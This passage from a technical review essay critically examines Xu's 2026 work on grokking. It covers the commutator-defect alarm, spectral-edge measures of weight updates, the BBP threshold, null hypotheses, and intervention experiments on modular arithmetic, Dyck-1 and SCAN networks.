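Xu's alarm fires at the first step where the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level (the median of the first three measurements). The lead time is the interval between the alarm and the grokking step, defined here as the first step with 90% test accuracy.

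In the fast regime, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, networks grokked four operations at around 3,000 steps. In all 12 runs, three seeds per operation, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking (1,117 on average). Xu reports a sign test with $p=2^{-12}$, which rejects the hypothesis that the alarm is equally likely to come before or after grokking. But this test is very easy to pass, and even the step at which training accuracy reaches 100% would pass it, because memorisation comes first in grokking by definition.

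Xu's slow regime uses a learning rate of 0.00005, a weight decay of 0.1 and a third layer. In this regime the model groks addition at around 570,000 steps, and the alarm comes first in both runs. The size of the lead is unclear because Xu gives it both as about 558,000 steps and as 55% of the time to grokking, which would be about 314,000 steps. In the run that Xu plots, the alarm fires near step 185,000 and grokking follows near step 585,000, a lead of about 400,000 steps.

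A third experiment varied only the learning rate, over six values from 0.00003 to 0.01. The average lead grew from 24% of the time to grokking at a rate of 0.003 to 95% at the slowest rate. Xu fitted a power law,

$$\text{lead}=C\,t_{\text{grok}}^{\,\alpha},$$

and found $\alpha=1.27$. An exponent above 1 means that slower runs get proportionally earlier warnings.

### Brackets and commands

Xu then applied the alarm, unchanged, to two other tasks. In Dyck-1, a network trained on only 50 strings reads a string of 24 brackets and outputs the nesting depth at each position. In SCAN, a network trained on 2,048 examples translates commands into sequences of actions.

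| | Modular arithmetic | Dyck-1 | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in network | 290,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Runs that grokked | up to 72 of 108 | 15 of 16 | 12 of 13 |
| Runs in the power-law fit | 43 | 14 | 11 |
| Exponent (standard error) | 1.27 (0.03) | 1.13 (0.10) | 1.18 (0.04) |
| Lead at slowest learning rate | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Test accuracy that counts as grokking | 90%, first time | 98%, three times running | 98%, three times running |

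In runs where the network grokked and a rise in the defect was detected, the rise never came after grokking, which is some evidence that the rise is not specific to arithmetic. One SCAN network, though, grokked without a detected rise. In arithmetic, the same four operations grokked at all six learning rates, which would make 72 runs with three seeds each, but only 43 had a detectable onset. Xu notes that at the fastest rates the rise coincides with grokking. It is therefore too strong to call the rise a necessary precondition, at least under this definition of it.

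The power law is less informative than it seems, because the lead is part of the grokking time. A timer that rings at step 1,000 in every run would have a lead of 1,000 steps for a network that groks at step 2,000, and 9,000 steps for one that groks at step 10,000. The grokking time grows fivefold and the lead ninefold, which gives an exponent of about 1.4 even though the timer does not depend on the network. Any event that is delayed by a smaller factor than grokking in slower runs will give an exponent above 1. The law also cannot hold for long runs, since the lead cannot exceed the grokking time. Xu's fit for SCAN, $0.149\,t^{1.18}$, passes that limit at about 39,000 steps. For the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

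A useful warning would help predict when a particular network will grok. On Dyck-1 at a learning rate of 0.0001, the alarms came at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and the networks grokked at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively, so the network with the earliest alarm grokked last. At a rate of 0.001, all three alarms came at step 200, and grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Measurements were taken every 100 steps, which makes step 200 no later than the third measurement, so the defect was already rising while Xu's rule was still establishing its early level.

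The length of the lead also depends on what counts as grokking. When Xu dated grokking to the first step with 95% accuracy for those last three networks, it occurred at steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000, and the leads shrank from 2,700–7,300 steps to 400–1,200. The choice matters even more at the highest learning rate, because accuracy on Dyck-1 crossed the 98% threshold 80 to 87 times in each run.

### Several tasks at once

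Xu reports that the alarm preceded grokking in all 42 cases from networks that learn two or three arithmetic tasks together. Fifteen of these cases are two-task networks. The other 27 come from nine three-task networks, each counted once per task, so they are not independent, and Xu's $p=2^{-27}$ overstates the evidence. The average lead was nearly the same for each of the three tasks. Xu interprets the alarm as a signal from the shared part of the network, so it does not indicate which task will generalise next.

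The lead varied widely and irregularly with weight decay. In the two-task networks, the lead was 53% of the grokking time at a decay of 1.0, 5% at 0.5, and 70% at 0.1. The three-task networks had a much smaller dip, with leads of 82%, 77% and 97% at the same three decay values.

The long leads at weak decay come from Xu's rule firing on the first jump in the defect. In the two-task runs with a decay of 0.3 or less, the defect jumps to between 100 and 5,000 times its early level, falls back, and jumps again, while its rolling median stays flat until just before grokking. A rule that waited for a sustained rise would raise fewer false alarms but would lose most of the lead on these runs.

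Xu describes tasks as generalising in a consistent order, with multiplication first, then the sum of squares, then addition. The individual runs only partly support this. All three seeds follow the order at a decay of 1.0, sometimes with large gaps. One network reached 90% on multiplication at step 17,900, on the sum of squares at 24,800 and on addition at 30,500. But across all five decay strengths, only 6 of the 15 runs follow the order strictly. Multiplication came first in 11 runs, tied for first in three and came last in one. The sum of squares came before addition in eight runs, after it in five and at the same step in two.

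With two tasks, multiplication led addition by 67 to 200 steps on average at decays of 0.2 and above, a gap of one or two measurements. At 0.1, addition led by an average of 866 steps. Xu mentions only one exception at that setting, of 100 steps, which is too small to produce that average.

Xu suggests that multiplication leads because it is nonlinear and that the sum of squares follows because it shares multiplicative structure. But when Xu trained separate networks on each operation, the sum of squares grokked first, at about 1,900 steps, followed by multiplication at 2,600 and addition at 2,900. The order therefore seems to depend on how the tasks interact, not just on the operations. Xu also compared the most negative Hessian eigenvalue of each task in the two-task networks. The task with the more negative value grokked first in two of three seeds, which could easily happen by chance.

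### Suppressing and amplifying movement outside the subspace

A signal can precede grokking without having any part in causing it, so Xu also intervened in training. To suppress movement outside the subspace, Xu split each gradient into an inside part and an outside part and kept only a fraction of the latter:

$$g\;\longrightarrow\;g_{\text{in}}+(1-s)\,g_{\text{out}}.$$

On single arithmetic tasks, removing 75% of the outside part from step 500 onwards delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, or 20–25%. Removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs. Xu also ran a control with random 16-dimensional subspaces, in which partial removal shifted grokking by fewer than 50 steps, but full removal again prevented it.

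The experiment with full suppression shows that any 16 directions are too few to train in. If Xu used the same 16 attention directions as for splitting the defect, the experiment also stopped all learning in the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the output matrix, while weight decay kept shrinking them. Such a network would be unlikely to generalise.

Partial suppression looks more specific to the learned directions, but the random-subspace control is weak. A random subspace contains almost none of the gradient, so suppressing everything outside it is nearly the same as multiplying the whole gradient by $1-s$. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely undoes that multiplication. A better control would use other directions that contain as much of the gradient as the learned ones.

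To amplify movement outside the 16 directions, Xu pushed the weights along the commutator gap every 50 steps, by 50 to 500 times the length of an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs, including controls with random pushes, grokked at about the usual time. For single arithmetic tasks, some movement outside the 16 directions is necessary in a rather trivial sense, but pushing the weights along the gap is not enough to make grokking happen earlier.

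On Dyck-1, a single push brought grokking forward from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, and suppression delayed it to about 4,500. Xu treats the delay as further proof of necessity, but the network still grokked, so the suppressed movement was at most helpful. The baseline of 2,900 matches the fastest of the three seeds, and the other two took 4,400 and 7,500 steps without any intervention. The effects may well be real, since each modified run started from the same weights as its baseline, but they are no larger than the differences between seeds and establish neither necessity nor sufficiency.

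The SCAN results are harder to interpret:

| Intervention on SCAN | Grokking step |
|---|---|
| None | 9,500–17,500 |
| Repeated noise outside the gradient direction | 8,500 |
| One large push along the gap | Did not grok |
| Removal of the outside part of the gradient | 28,500 |
| Penalty on the outside part | Did not grok |

Xu reports that adding noise gave a 32% speed-up over the fastest baseline, but going from 9,500 to 8,500 steps is a speed-up of 11%. In the learning-rate experiment, three unmodified networks with the same learning rate grokked at steps 6,500 to 7,200, sooner than the network with added noise. The delay under suppression is large enough to take more seriously. However, removal only delayed grokking, while the nominally softer penalty prevented it within the training budget, so the penalty may have disrupted training in some other way. Again, these results don't establish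 that the curvature is necessary or sufficient for grokking.

The multi-task networks seem far more sensitive. In a two-task network, removing 1% of the outside gradient delayed grokking by 29% and removing 7% delayed it by 203%. With 10–25% removed, the network did not grok within 50,000 steps, but with 50% removed it grokked at about step 36,900. Three-task networks also failed to grok at every level Xu tested from 10% to 25%, the highest level tested.

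Xu attributes the recovery to an alternative route to generalisation that opens only under strong suppression. But these results come from a single seed, and another experiment in the same paper contradicts them. In that experiment, suppression at 25% only delayed grokking in the two-task network with the same seed, from 13,900 to 23,700 steps. Until someone repeats the experiment with more seeds, the simplest explanation is that grokking times vary a lot between runs and that some of the failed runs would have grokked with more training.

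All of Xu's amplification experiments used networks that would have grokked anyway. A proper test of whether the defect is sufficient for grokking would amplify it in networks that otherwise never grok, such as those without weight decay.

### Scoring the alarm

The defect's rise before grokking is of little use as a warning because the defect also rises in networks that never grok. In the networks that never learned $a^2+ab+b^2$ or $a^3+ab$, it rises to 30–50 times its early level, well past the tenfold threshold. In networks that grok, it eventually rises to at least 513 times its early level. But Xu found that this difference appears only in retrospect, because the two groups overlap early in training, when a warning would be useful. The defect also rises comparably when networks are trained without weight decay on operations they normally grok. Xu therefore concludes in the single-task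 paper that the defect does not predict whether a network will grok.

The paper on Dyck-1 and SCAN is more optimistic. It recommends the defect as a practical monitoring tool and reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay. However, Xu counted how many controls grokked, and a false-positive rate depends on how many triggered the alarm.

Xu doesn't explain the choice of ten times the early level or the floor of 20, or say that either was fixed before the arithmetic runs. Xu does reuse the rule unchanged on two new tasks, which counts in its favour, and lists the rule's sensitivity to the threshold as a limitation.

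*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes a stricter test. The forecaster fixes the rule in advance, applies it once to new runs, and reports both how early the warning came and the share of false alarms among runs in which the ability never appears. Many promising signals fail this test. In one collection of arithmetic runs, some networks had built much of the right internal structure but could not generalise, and no signal that Howe tried kept false alarms to 5%. A spectral signal that had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning also failed on new runs.

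Forecasting is possible in some settings. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when each formed an attention component that looks at the preceding symbol. The timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models learned to continue repeated sequences (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps. The warning sign did not appear in any of the ten comparable models trained without repetition. But when Howe switched to an artificial language in which the component is useful in itself, the warning sign appeared in all ten models that could not learn the skill.

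The closest comparison for grokking is Wang, Ying and Kanamori's *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026). They tracked the probabilities that a network assigns to correct answers in modular addition, and raised an alarm when the error of a simple linear model of their recent evolution exceeded ten times its usual level in two successive windows. On new seeds, the alarm came before grokking in four of five networks, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, close to Xu's 1,117. It also fired in 6 of the 12 networks that never grokked. Lowering the threshold to five times and requiring only one window caught all five, but gave false alarms in 11 of the 12. On the seeds the researchers had used before, the original rule caught none of the networks that grokked.

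## The spectral edge and how it is measured

The spectral edge is the widest gap among the singular values of recent weight updates. Finding it requires only saved copies of the weights, whereas measuring the commutator defect requires extra gradients.

### From updates to a gap

Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at checkpoint $t$, and let $\delta_t=\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$ be the update that follows. Xu stacks $W$ consecutive updates as the rows of a matrix $X$, the update window, and multiplies it by its own transpose:

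$$X=\begin{pmatrix}\delta_{1}^\top\\ \vdots\\ \delta_{W}^\top\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=XX^\top,\qquad G_{ij}=\delta_i\cdot\delta_j.$$

The result, $G$, is the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the updates, and the other entries measure how far pairs of updates point the same way. The two updates from the earlier example, $(5,4)$ and $(4,5)$, have the Gram matrix

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}41&40\\40&41\end{pmatrix},$$

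with eigenvalues 81 and 1, the squares of the singular values 9 and 1.

Even the positions of a random walk seem to have a preferred direction. Using updates instead avoids this problem, because a matrix of independent random updates of equal length has nearly equal singular values and therefore shows no gap.

For a model with $10^8$ weights and a window of 10, $X$ has 10 rows and $10^8$ columns. One could look for its main directions by diagonalising $X^\top X$, but that matrix has $10^{16}$ entries, which would take up about 40 petabytes. The Gram matrix has only 100 entries, 55 of them distinct, and has the same nonzero eigenvalues. To see why, take an eigenvector $u$ with $XX^\top u=\lambda u$ and multiply both sides by $X^\top$:

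$$X^\top X\,(X^\top u)=\lambda\,(X^\top u).$$

So $X^\top u$ is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue. It is a weighted sum of the ten updates, so each main direction in weight space is easy to recover from the small matrix. The method loses no information, because ten updates span at most ten dimensions.

The next step is to list the singular values from largest to smallest, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_W$, and divide each by the one after it. The gap position $k^*$ is the place where this ratio is largest, and the gap ratio $R$ is its value there:

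$$k^*=\arg\max_j\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_{j+1}},\qquad R=\frac{\sigma_{k^*}}{\sigma_{k^*+1}}.$$

Two windows of four updates show how the gap can move:

| Singular values | Consecutive ratios | Gap position | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 3, 2.8 | 1.67, 2.00, 1.07 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 10, 3.2, 3, 2.8 | 3.13, 1.07, 1.07 | 1 | 3.13 |

Two directions stand out from the rest in the first window, but only one does in the second. The gap after the second singular value has closed and a gap after the first has opened, although only one of the four numbers has changed.

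Xu describes each shift in $k^*$ as a phase transition, but $k^*$ can shift without any abrupt change in the singular values. Suppose the second singular value falls smoothly from 6 to 3.2. The jump in $k^*$ comes when the first two ratios are equal, which happens at $\sqrt{30}\approx5.48$. Both ratios are then 1.83, so the ratio at the old gap has fallen only from 2 to 1.83.

The theory's central claim, that transitions occur when the gap at $k^*$ closes, has a related difficulty. The largest ratio can equal 1 only if all the singular values are equal. Otherwise, $k^*$ moves to the largest remaining gap, so the gap at $k^*$ stays open. The claim makes sense only for a gap at a fixed position, such as between the second and third singular values.

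### Competing definitions

Xu does not always place the gap at the largest ratio. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) states that rule but departs from it for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The largest ratio in GPT-2 is the first or the second, depending on the stage of training. Xu places the edge at the third because, with windows of 10 updates, $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ correlates most strongly with the loss on held-out text (0.870, against 0.858 for $\sigma_4/\sigma_5$). With windows of 20 or 30 updates, the first ratio correlates most strongly.

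In the later theoretical paper, Xu acknowledges both conventions and reports that the position with the best correlation is one higher than the position with the largest ratio. Xu suggests that the largest ratio marks directions that have already separated, while the next position marks where learning is active. This may be right, but if Xu picks a gap because it follows the loss, that match is no longer independent evidence for the theory.

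A second variation deals with very small singular values. If the last two in a window of ten are 0.28 and 0.14, their ratio is 2 and may be the largest in the list, even though almost no movement lies in those directions. For smaller networks, Xu therefore weights each ratio by the singular value's share of the total:

$$k^*_w=\arg\max_j\;\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i\sigma_i}\cdot\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_{j+1}}.$$

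Besides removing unimportant ratios, this rule can change where the gap falls. In the first of the two example windows, the weighted scores are 0.76, 0.55 and 0.15, so the gap is at position 1 instead of 2, and by this rule it did not move between the two windows. Position 2 can score higher than position 1 only if the second ratio is greater than the square of the first, so the rule strongly favours a single dominant direction.

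The choice of rule affects Xu's results for modular arithmetic. Of the 12 runs that grokked, the weighted rule puts the final gap at position 1 in nine runs and at position 8 or 9, the very end of the list, in the other three. The unweighted rule puts it at position 1 in only four runs. For the networks that learned brackets and commands, Xu reports a gap position of 1 in every run that grokked. But the windows for brackets contained only three updates, so the gap position had to be 1 or 2.

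Xu's grokking experiments mostly use a different quantity, the sub-leading gap:

$$g_{23}=\sigma_2^2-\sigma_3^2.$$

This is the difference between two eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. The paper on functional modes writes the same quantity as $\sigma_2-\sigma_3$, using $\sigma$ for an eigenvalue. The theoretical paper also uses the difference between singular values, $g=\sigma_{k^*}-\sigma_{k^*+1}$. Between the two example windows, the difference between singular values at position 2 falls from 3 to 0.2, a factor of 15, and the difference between their squares falls from 27 to 1.24, a factor of 22.

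Unlike the gap ratio, both differences depend on the size of the updates. Halving the length of every update leaves all the ratios unchanged but reduces $g_{23}$ to a quarter of its value. Xu reports that $g_{23}$ falls about 40-fold on average before modular-arithmetic networks grok. If the updates became 6.3 times shorter, $g_{23}$ would fall by that much even if the movement were divided among directions in the same way. A fall in $g_{23}$ therefore needs to be compared with the total length of the updates, or with $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$.

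Xu also interprets the fall differently in the two papers. In the functional-modes paper, Xu takes it to mean that the top two directions are separating from the rest, but in the paper on brackets and commands, Xu takes it to mean that the updates are collapsing onto a single direction. The second reading fits the formula better, because at a fixed update size a smaller $g_{23}$ brings the second singular value closer to the third.

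Ratios also depend on whether $\sigma$ denotes an eigenvalue or a singular value. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) reports a $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ of about 300 for a two-layer network on modular addition, where $\sigma$ is again an eigenvalue. The corresponding ratio of singular values is about 17.

The word "edge" originally meant a boundary in the list of singular values and later came to mean the directions above that boundary. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026), it means only the leading direction, $v_1$.

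| Work | Updates in window | Meaning of "edge" | Main measure of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, on training trajectories | 10–30 | Boundary between signal and noise | Largest ratio, or ratio that best follows the loss |
| Xu, on the theory | 3, 5 or 10 in most tests | Boundary between stronger and weaker signals | Largest ratio; $\sigma_2^2-\sigma_3^2$ |
| Xu, on functional modes | 20 | Block of leading directions | $\sigma_2^2-\sigma_3^2$ |
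| Xu, on the lifecycle | 5 | Leading direction | $\sigma_2^2-\sigma_3^2$ |

The windows also differ in which weights they cover. Xu uses the whole network for language models but only the attention matrices for most of the grokking experiments. In some tests, the "gap" is between singular values of a weight matrix rather than those of the updates. The two gaps can move in opposite directions. In the networks that learned brackets, the gap in the weight matrix opened while $g_{23}$ for the updates shrank.

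Measurement error matters most when the gap is small. To save storage, Xu uses a random projection to reduce each update to 100 numbers, which approximately preserves the inner products in the Gram matrix. For GPT-2, the average error in the gap is 5.7%. The average $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ in that model is only about 1.08, so an error of this size could hide most of the ratio's excess over 1.

### The edge of stability

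The spectral edge is easy to confuse with the edge of stability, which concerns the curvature of the loss. As in the example of the narrow valley, gradient descent overshoots further with each step in any direction where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This threshold is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a neural network tends to move towards $2/\eta$ during training and then hover there. Theoretical work on this behaviour continues, for instance in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

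The edge of stability depends on the shape of the loss at the network's current position, while the spectral edge depends on where the network has recently moved. Either can occur without the other. On the round bowl $L=\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, every step of gradient descent points at the minimum, so the updates are parallel and only one singular value is nonzero. The gap is as wide as it can be, yet the curvature is 1, far below 2,000. Conversely, a network at the edge of stability bounces across a steep valley, but if the checkpoints are 200 steps apart, most of this bouncing cancels within each update and hardly affects the window.

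Xu argues that the two edges mark roughly the same event. In the theory, a direction becomes active when its curvature exceeds about $1/(\eta W)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $W$ is the number of steps in the window. For a window of two steps, this threshold is $1/(2\eta)$, a quarter of $2/\eta$, which Xu counts as the same order of magnitude. For a window of ten steps at a learning rate of 0.001, the threshold is 100, a twentieth of $2/\eta$. If each of the ten updates covers 200 steps, as in Xu's short-story model, the threshold falls to 0.5 by the same reasoning. Because the researcher chooses the window, the two thresholds can't be the same property of the network.

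Xu also suggests that gradient descent can keep only a few directions at the edge of stability at once, which would explain why $k^*$ never exceeds 3 in most of the experiments. Xu has no proof of this and lists it as an open question.

### When a signal emerges from noise

The other idea that people might confuse with the spectral edge is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) threshold, named after three mathematicians who published the underlying result in 2005. Suppose a matrix consists of random noise plus one consistent direction of strength $d$. If $d$ is small, the leading singular value looks just like those of pure noise. Above a critical strength, it separates from them. For $W$ updates of $p$ weights, where the noise in each weight has standard deviation $\nu$, Xu gives the critical strength as

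$$d_{\text{crit}}=\nu\,\big(p(W-1)\big)^{1/4}.$$

At first, Xu treated the spectral edge as a boundary of this sort, with learning above it and noise below. The theoretical paper rejects that view. There Xu argues that even the smallest singular value lies far above the BBP threshold, so all of them represent signal and the threshold says nothing useful. The gap must then separate stronger signals from weaker ones. (A later passage of the same paper again describes directions below the edge as undetectable in noise.)

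The argument depends on an estimate of $\nu$. Xu takes it to be at most $\eta/\sqrt{Bp}$, where $B$ is the number of examples in a mini-batch. With $\eta=10^{-3}$, $B=20$, $W=10$ and $p=1.6\times10^8$, the critical strength is then

$$\frac{\eta\,(W-1)^{1/4}}{B^{1/2}\,p^{1/4}}\approx\frac{10^{-3}\times1.73}{4.47\times112}\approx3.4\times10^{-6}.$$

Xu gives the threshold as 1.3, nearly 400,000 times the value that the stated formula and inputs produce. Taken at face value, correcting it would help Xu's case, because the smallest singular values are at least 12 and would exceed the threshold by a factor of millions instead of about nine. But Xu also reports measured ratios between 8 and 63, which cannot come from the stated formula and inputs.

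The noise estimate is implausible. It implies that the random part of a whole update has length $\nu\sqrt p=\eta/\sqrt B$, or about 0.0002. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, so a single step can move every weight by about $\eta$. Across $1.6\times10^8$ weights, the step's length can reach about 13. Over 200 steps, purely random movement could reach a length of about 180. Noise could therefore produce singular values as large as those Xu observed.

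There is also a problem that no estimate of $\nu$ can fix. The BBP threshold applies to the strength of a signal before noise is added, but Xu compares it with the singular values of the updates, which already include the noise. A window of pure noise has singular values of about $\nu\sqrt p$. Dividing by the threshold gives

$$\frac{\nu\sqrt p}{\nu\,(p(W-1))^{1/4}}=\left(\frac{p}{W-1}\right)^{1/4}\approx65.$$

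Pure noise would thus pass Xu's test with a score of 65, higher than that of any real window, so the test can't show that the smaller singular values represent signal.

Xu is right that the detection threshold is low. Because there are many more weights than updates, noise adds almost the same amount to every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, so a consistent direction can stand out even if it is only 1/65 as strong as the noise. This makes weak signals easy to detect, but it does not mean the rest of the spectrum is signal.

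The spectral edge may be a boundary between signal and noise. Suppose each of ten updates is the sum of a shared drift of length 1 and independent noise of length 1. The Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of 11 and nine of about 1, so the gap position is 1 and the gap ratio is $\sqrt{11}\approx3.3$. Everything below the gap is noise. With a window of 20 updates, the ratio rises to $\sqrt{21}\approx4.6$ even though the training is the same, so it is risky to compare gap ratios from windows of different sizes.

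### What counts as a large gap

To judge whether a gap is real, we need to know how large a gap could appear by chance. Xu's null hypothesis is that all the signals in the window are equally strong. Under this hypothesis, with $W=10$ and $p=10^8$, Xu calculates that the largest ratio of consecutive eigenvalues would stay below 1.0006 in 95% of cases. By this standard, even a ratio of 1.01 is highly significant.

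This null hypothesis, that updates have equal lengths and independent random directions, is very easy to reject. A steady drift, such as the pull of weight decay towards zero, violates it and produces a gap without any learning. So does a single long update. For example, three updates at right angles with lengths 2, 1 and 1 have a gap ratio of 2, even though they share no direction.

Momentum is a further cause when a window contains single training steps. Adam and AdamW follow a running average of past gradients, which at the usual setting of 0.9 keeps 90% of the old average at each step. Suppose the gradients are pure noise. Two updates that are $s$ steps apart then have a cosine of about $0.9^s$, so neighbouring updates are strongly correlated. For a window of ten, the Gram matrix is proportional to

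$$G_{ij}=0.9^{|i-j|},$$

and the first three ratios of its singular values are 2.25, 1.72 and 1.42. A network that learns nothing would show a gap at position 1 with a ratio more than twice as large as the null hypothesis allows.

Momentum matters much less when checkpoints are far apart. When each update covers 200 steps, the same calculation gives a correlation of only about 0.025 between neighbouring updates, and the largest ratio is below 1.01. Momentum therefore can't explain the gaps in Xu's language models. It is a more serious concern for the functional-modes paper, which defines an update as the change over one training step.

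In the two-layer network, the result depended on the window size. Xu measured the network's updates every epoch and looked for a rapid rise in the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the third. With windows of 5 or 10, the rise also appeared in all three control runs, which had no weight decay and did not grok, but with windows of 20 or 30 it appeared in none of them. The late ratio in the controls fell from 8.0 with a window of 5 to 1.3 with a window of 20. The networks that grokked reached about 285 with a window of 20. Momentum acting on pure noise would give only about 2.4, so a ratio of 285 is not an artefact of correlated updates.

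Xu recognises that the simple null hypothesis is not enough and lists a more realistic one as an open problem. For now, Xu recommends cut-offs for the gap ratio, from 1.05 for very clean measurements to 1.20–1.30 where the smaller eigenvalues vary by more than 20%. In GPT-2 these eigenvalues vary by 26–50%, so the 1.20–1.30 cut-off applies, but the ratio that Xu treats as the edge peaks at about 1.12.

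A fairer comparison would feed random gradients through the same optimiser, with the same weight decay, learning rates, checkpoint spacing and window. That would show how much of the gap comes from the training procedure alone. A second comparison could add a constant drift of the observed size, to test whether the gap reflects anything more than the network's steady movement in one direction.

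## Whether the gap changes before networks generalise

The main evidence linking the spectral edge to grokking is Xu's comparison of 24 networks trained with weight decay, all of which grokked, and 24 trained without it. In the latest version of the theoretical paper, Xu reports the expected change in the gap in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of the 24 without.

### What the theory predicts

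According to the theory, the delay in grokking is the time it takes for a gap to form. The direction in weight space that leads to generalisation exists early in training, but several other directions have similar singular values, and directions in such a cluster are unstable. Consider what a small disturbance does to a matrix with eigenvalues $a$ and $b$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&0\\0&b\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}a&1\\1&b\end{pmatrix}.$$

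The disturbance rotates the leading direction by 5.7° if $a$ and $b$ differ by 10, and by 38° if they differ by 0.5. In general, the Davis–Kahan theorem limits the rotation to roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the gap. Xu argues that once a gap opens, the generalising direction is stable enough for the network to make steady progress along it, and test accuracy jumps.

This explains at most why movement along a direction becomes steady. A direction that only helps the network memorise becomes just as stable when its gap opens. Xu therefore adds the condition that a step along the new direction that lowers the training loss must also lower the loss on unseen data. The size of the gap doesn't determine whether this condition holds.

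For the gap $g=\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}$ between neighbouring singular values of the updates, Xu derives the approximate equation

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=-\eta\,(h_k-h_{k+1})\,\bar\sigma-\eta\,(\bar h+\lambda)\,g+\eta W\left(\frac{a_k^2}{\sigma_k}-\frac{a_{k+1}^2}{\sigma_{k+1}}\right).$$

Here $h_k$ is the curvature of the loss along direction $k$, and $a_k$ is how strongly the gradient and weight decay together push the weights along it. Bars denote averages over the two directions, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $W$ the number of updates in the window. The middle term shrinks the gap when $\bar h+\lambda$ is positive, and the other two terms can widen or narrow it.

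The gap can therefore open or close before a network groks, and Xu counts both as support for the theory. A gap opens in Dyck-1 and SCAN, while in modular arithmetic one gap closes and another opens. The equation cannot predict which will happen without measured curvatures and gradients, so the direction of the change is a weak test of the theory and its timing is a better one.

### The 48 runs

The tasks are those in Xu's work on curvature: modular arithmetic, brackets (Dyck-1) and commands (SCAN). A network counts as grokking when its test accuracy first exceeds 95%. Grokking took 1,800–3,600 steps in single-task arithmetic, 600–1,400 in Dyck-1 and 2,500–4,000 in SCAN.

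| Task | Network | Runs with and without weight decay | Updates in window | Average fall in $g_{23}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation modulo 97 | 2 layers, 290,000 weights | 12 and 12 | 10 | About 40 times |
| Dyck-1 | 2 layers, 150,000 weights | 3 and 3 | 3 | About 33 times |
| SCAN | 6-layer encoder–decoder, 1.5 million weights | 3 and 3 | 5 | About 43 times |
| Two or three operations together | About 300,000 weights | 6 and 6 | – | Not given |

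Xu includes the last six pairs of runs in the count but gives no values of $g_{23}$ for them. Xu also acknowledges that $g_{23}$ falls in the Dyck-1 and SCAN controls, so the figure of 1 in 24 can't simply be the number of controls in which $g_{23}$ fell.

A more basic problem is that the controls all lack weight decay, so any quantity that weight decay strongly affects, such as the size of the weights, will separate the two groups. In Xu's plots for Dyck-1, the query matrix (one of the weight matrices in an attention layer) shrinks in the runs with weight decay and stays large in the others, so its size separates those six runs as well as the gap does.

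The March 2026 version of the paper calls the theory "the spectral edge thesis". The May version mostly uses "analysis" instead, and its new title presents the work as an "analytical-empirical study". It also reports one exception among the 24 controls, where the March version reported none. Xu updated the summary table to match but left the claim of "0% false positives" in the paragraph below it.

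Xu also changed what the test measures. The earlier version used the singular values or eigenvalues of weight matrices, although the theory is about updates. The later version adds measurements of the updates. Xu had defended using weight matrices by arguing that the Davis–Kahan theorem applies to any matrix. That is true, but the equation for the gap applies only to updates, and the theorem does not connect a gap in a weight matrix to generalisation.

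### Brackets and commands

For Dyck-1 and SCAN, Xu measured the ratio of the two largest singular values of the query matrix:

| Task | Grokking step | Ratio at grokking | Ratio at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 600 | 1.13 | 3,187 |
| Dyck-1 | 1,000 | 1.09 | 1,756 |
| Dyck-1 | 1,400 | 1.19 | 2,841 |
| SCAN | 2,500 | 1.02 | 6.3 |
| SCAN | 3,000 | 1.05 | 12.4 |
| SCAN | 4,000 | 1.11 | 8.7 |
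| Dyck-1, no weight decay | Never | – | Below 1.2 |
| SCAN, no weight decay | Never | – | Below 1.1 |

When these networks grokked, their ratios were about the same as the controls', so the ratio could not have distinguished a network that had just generalised from one that never would. The gap opened only afterwards. If generalisation were delayed because this gap took time to form, the gap should have opened first.

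Xu attributes the later rise to weight decay, which keeps pushing the second singular value towards zero. This explanation fits the training settings well, because at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, a direction that the gradient no longer supports shrinks 3,000-fold in about 8,000 steps. The gap in the query matrix therefore results from continued training after the network has generalised.

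In the updates of the same networks, $g_{23}$ shrinks. This is compatible with a gap opening in the weights, because updates measure how much the weights are still changing. Suppose one direction of a weight matrix keeps its strength while the rest of the matrix, and the fluctuations in it, halve at each checkpoint. After three checkpoints, the ratio of the first two singular values of the weights is 8 times larger. The updates are 8 times smaller, so $g_{23}$, which is a difference of squares, is 64 times smaller.

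In these two tasks, $g_{23}$ falls both in the runs that grok and in the controls, which do not grok, so the fall is best understood as a sign that training is settling down.

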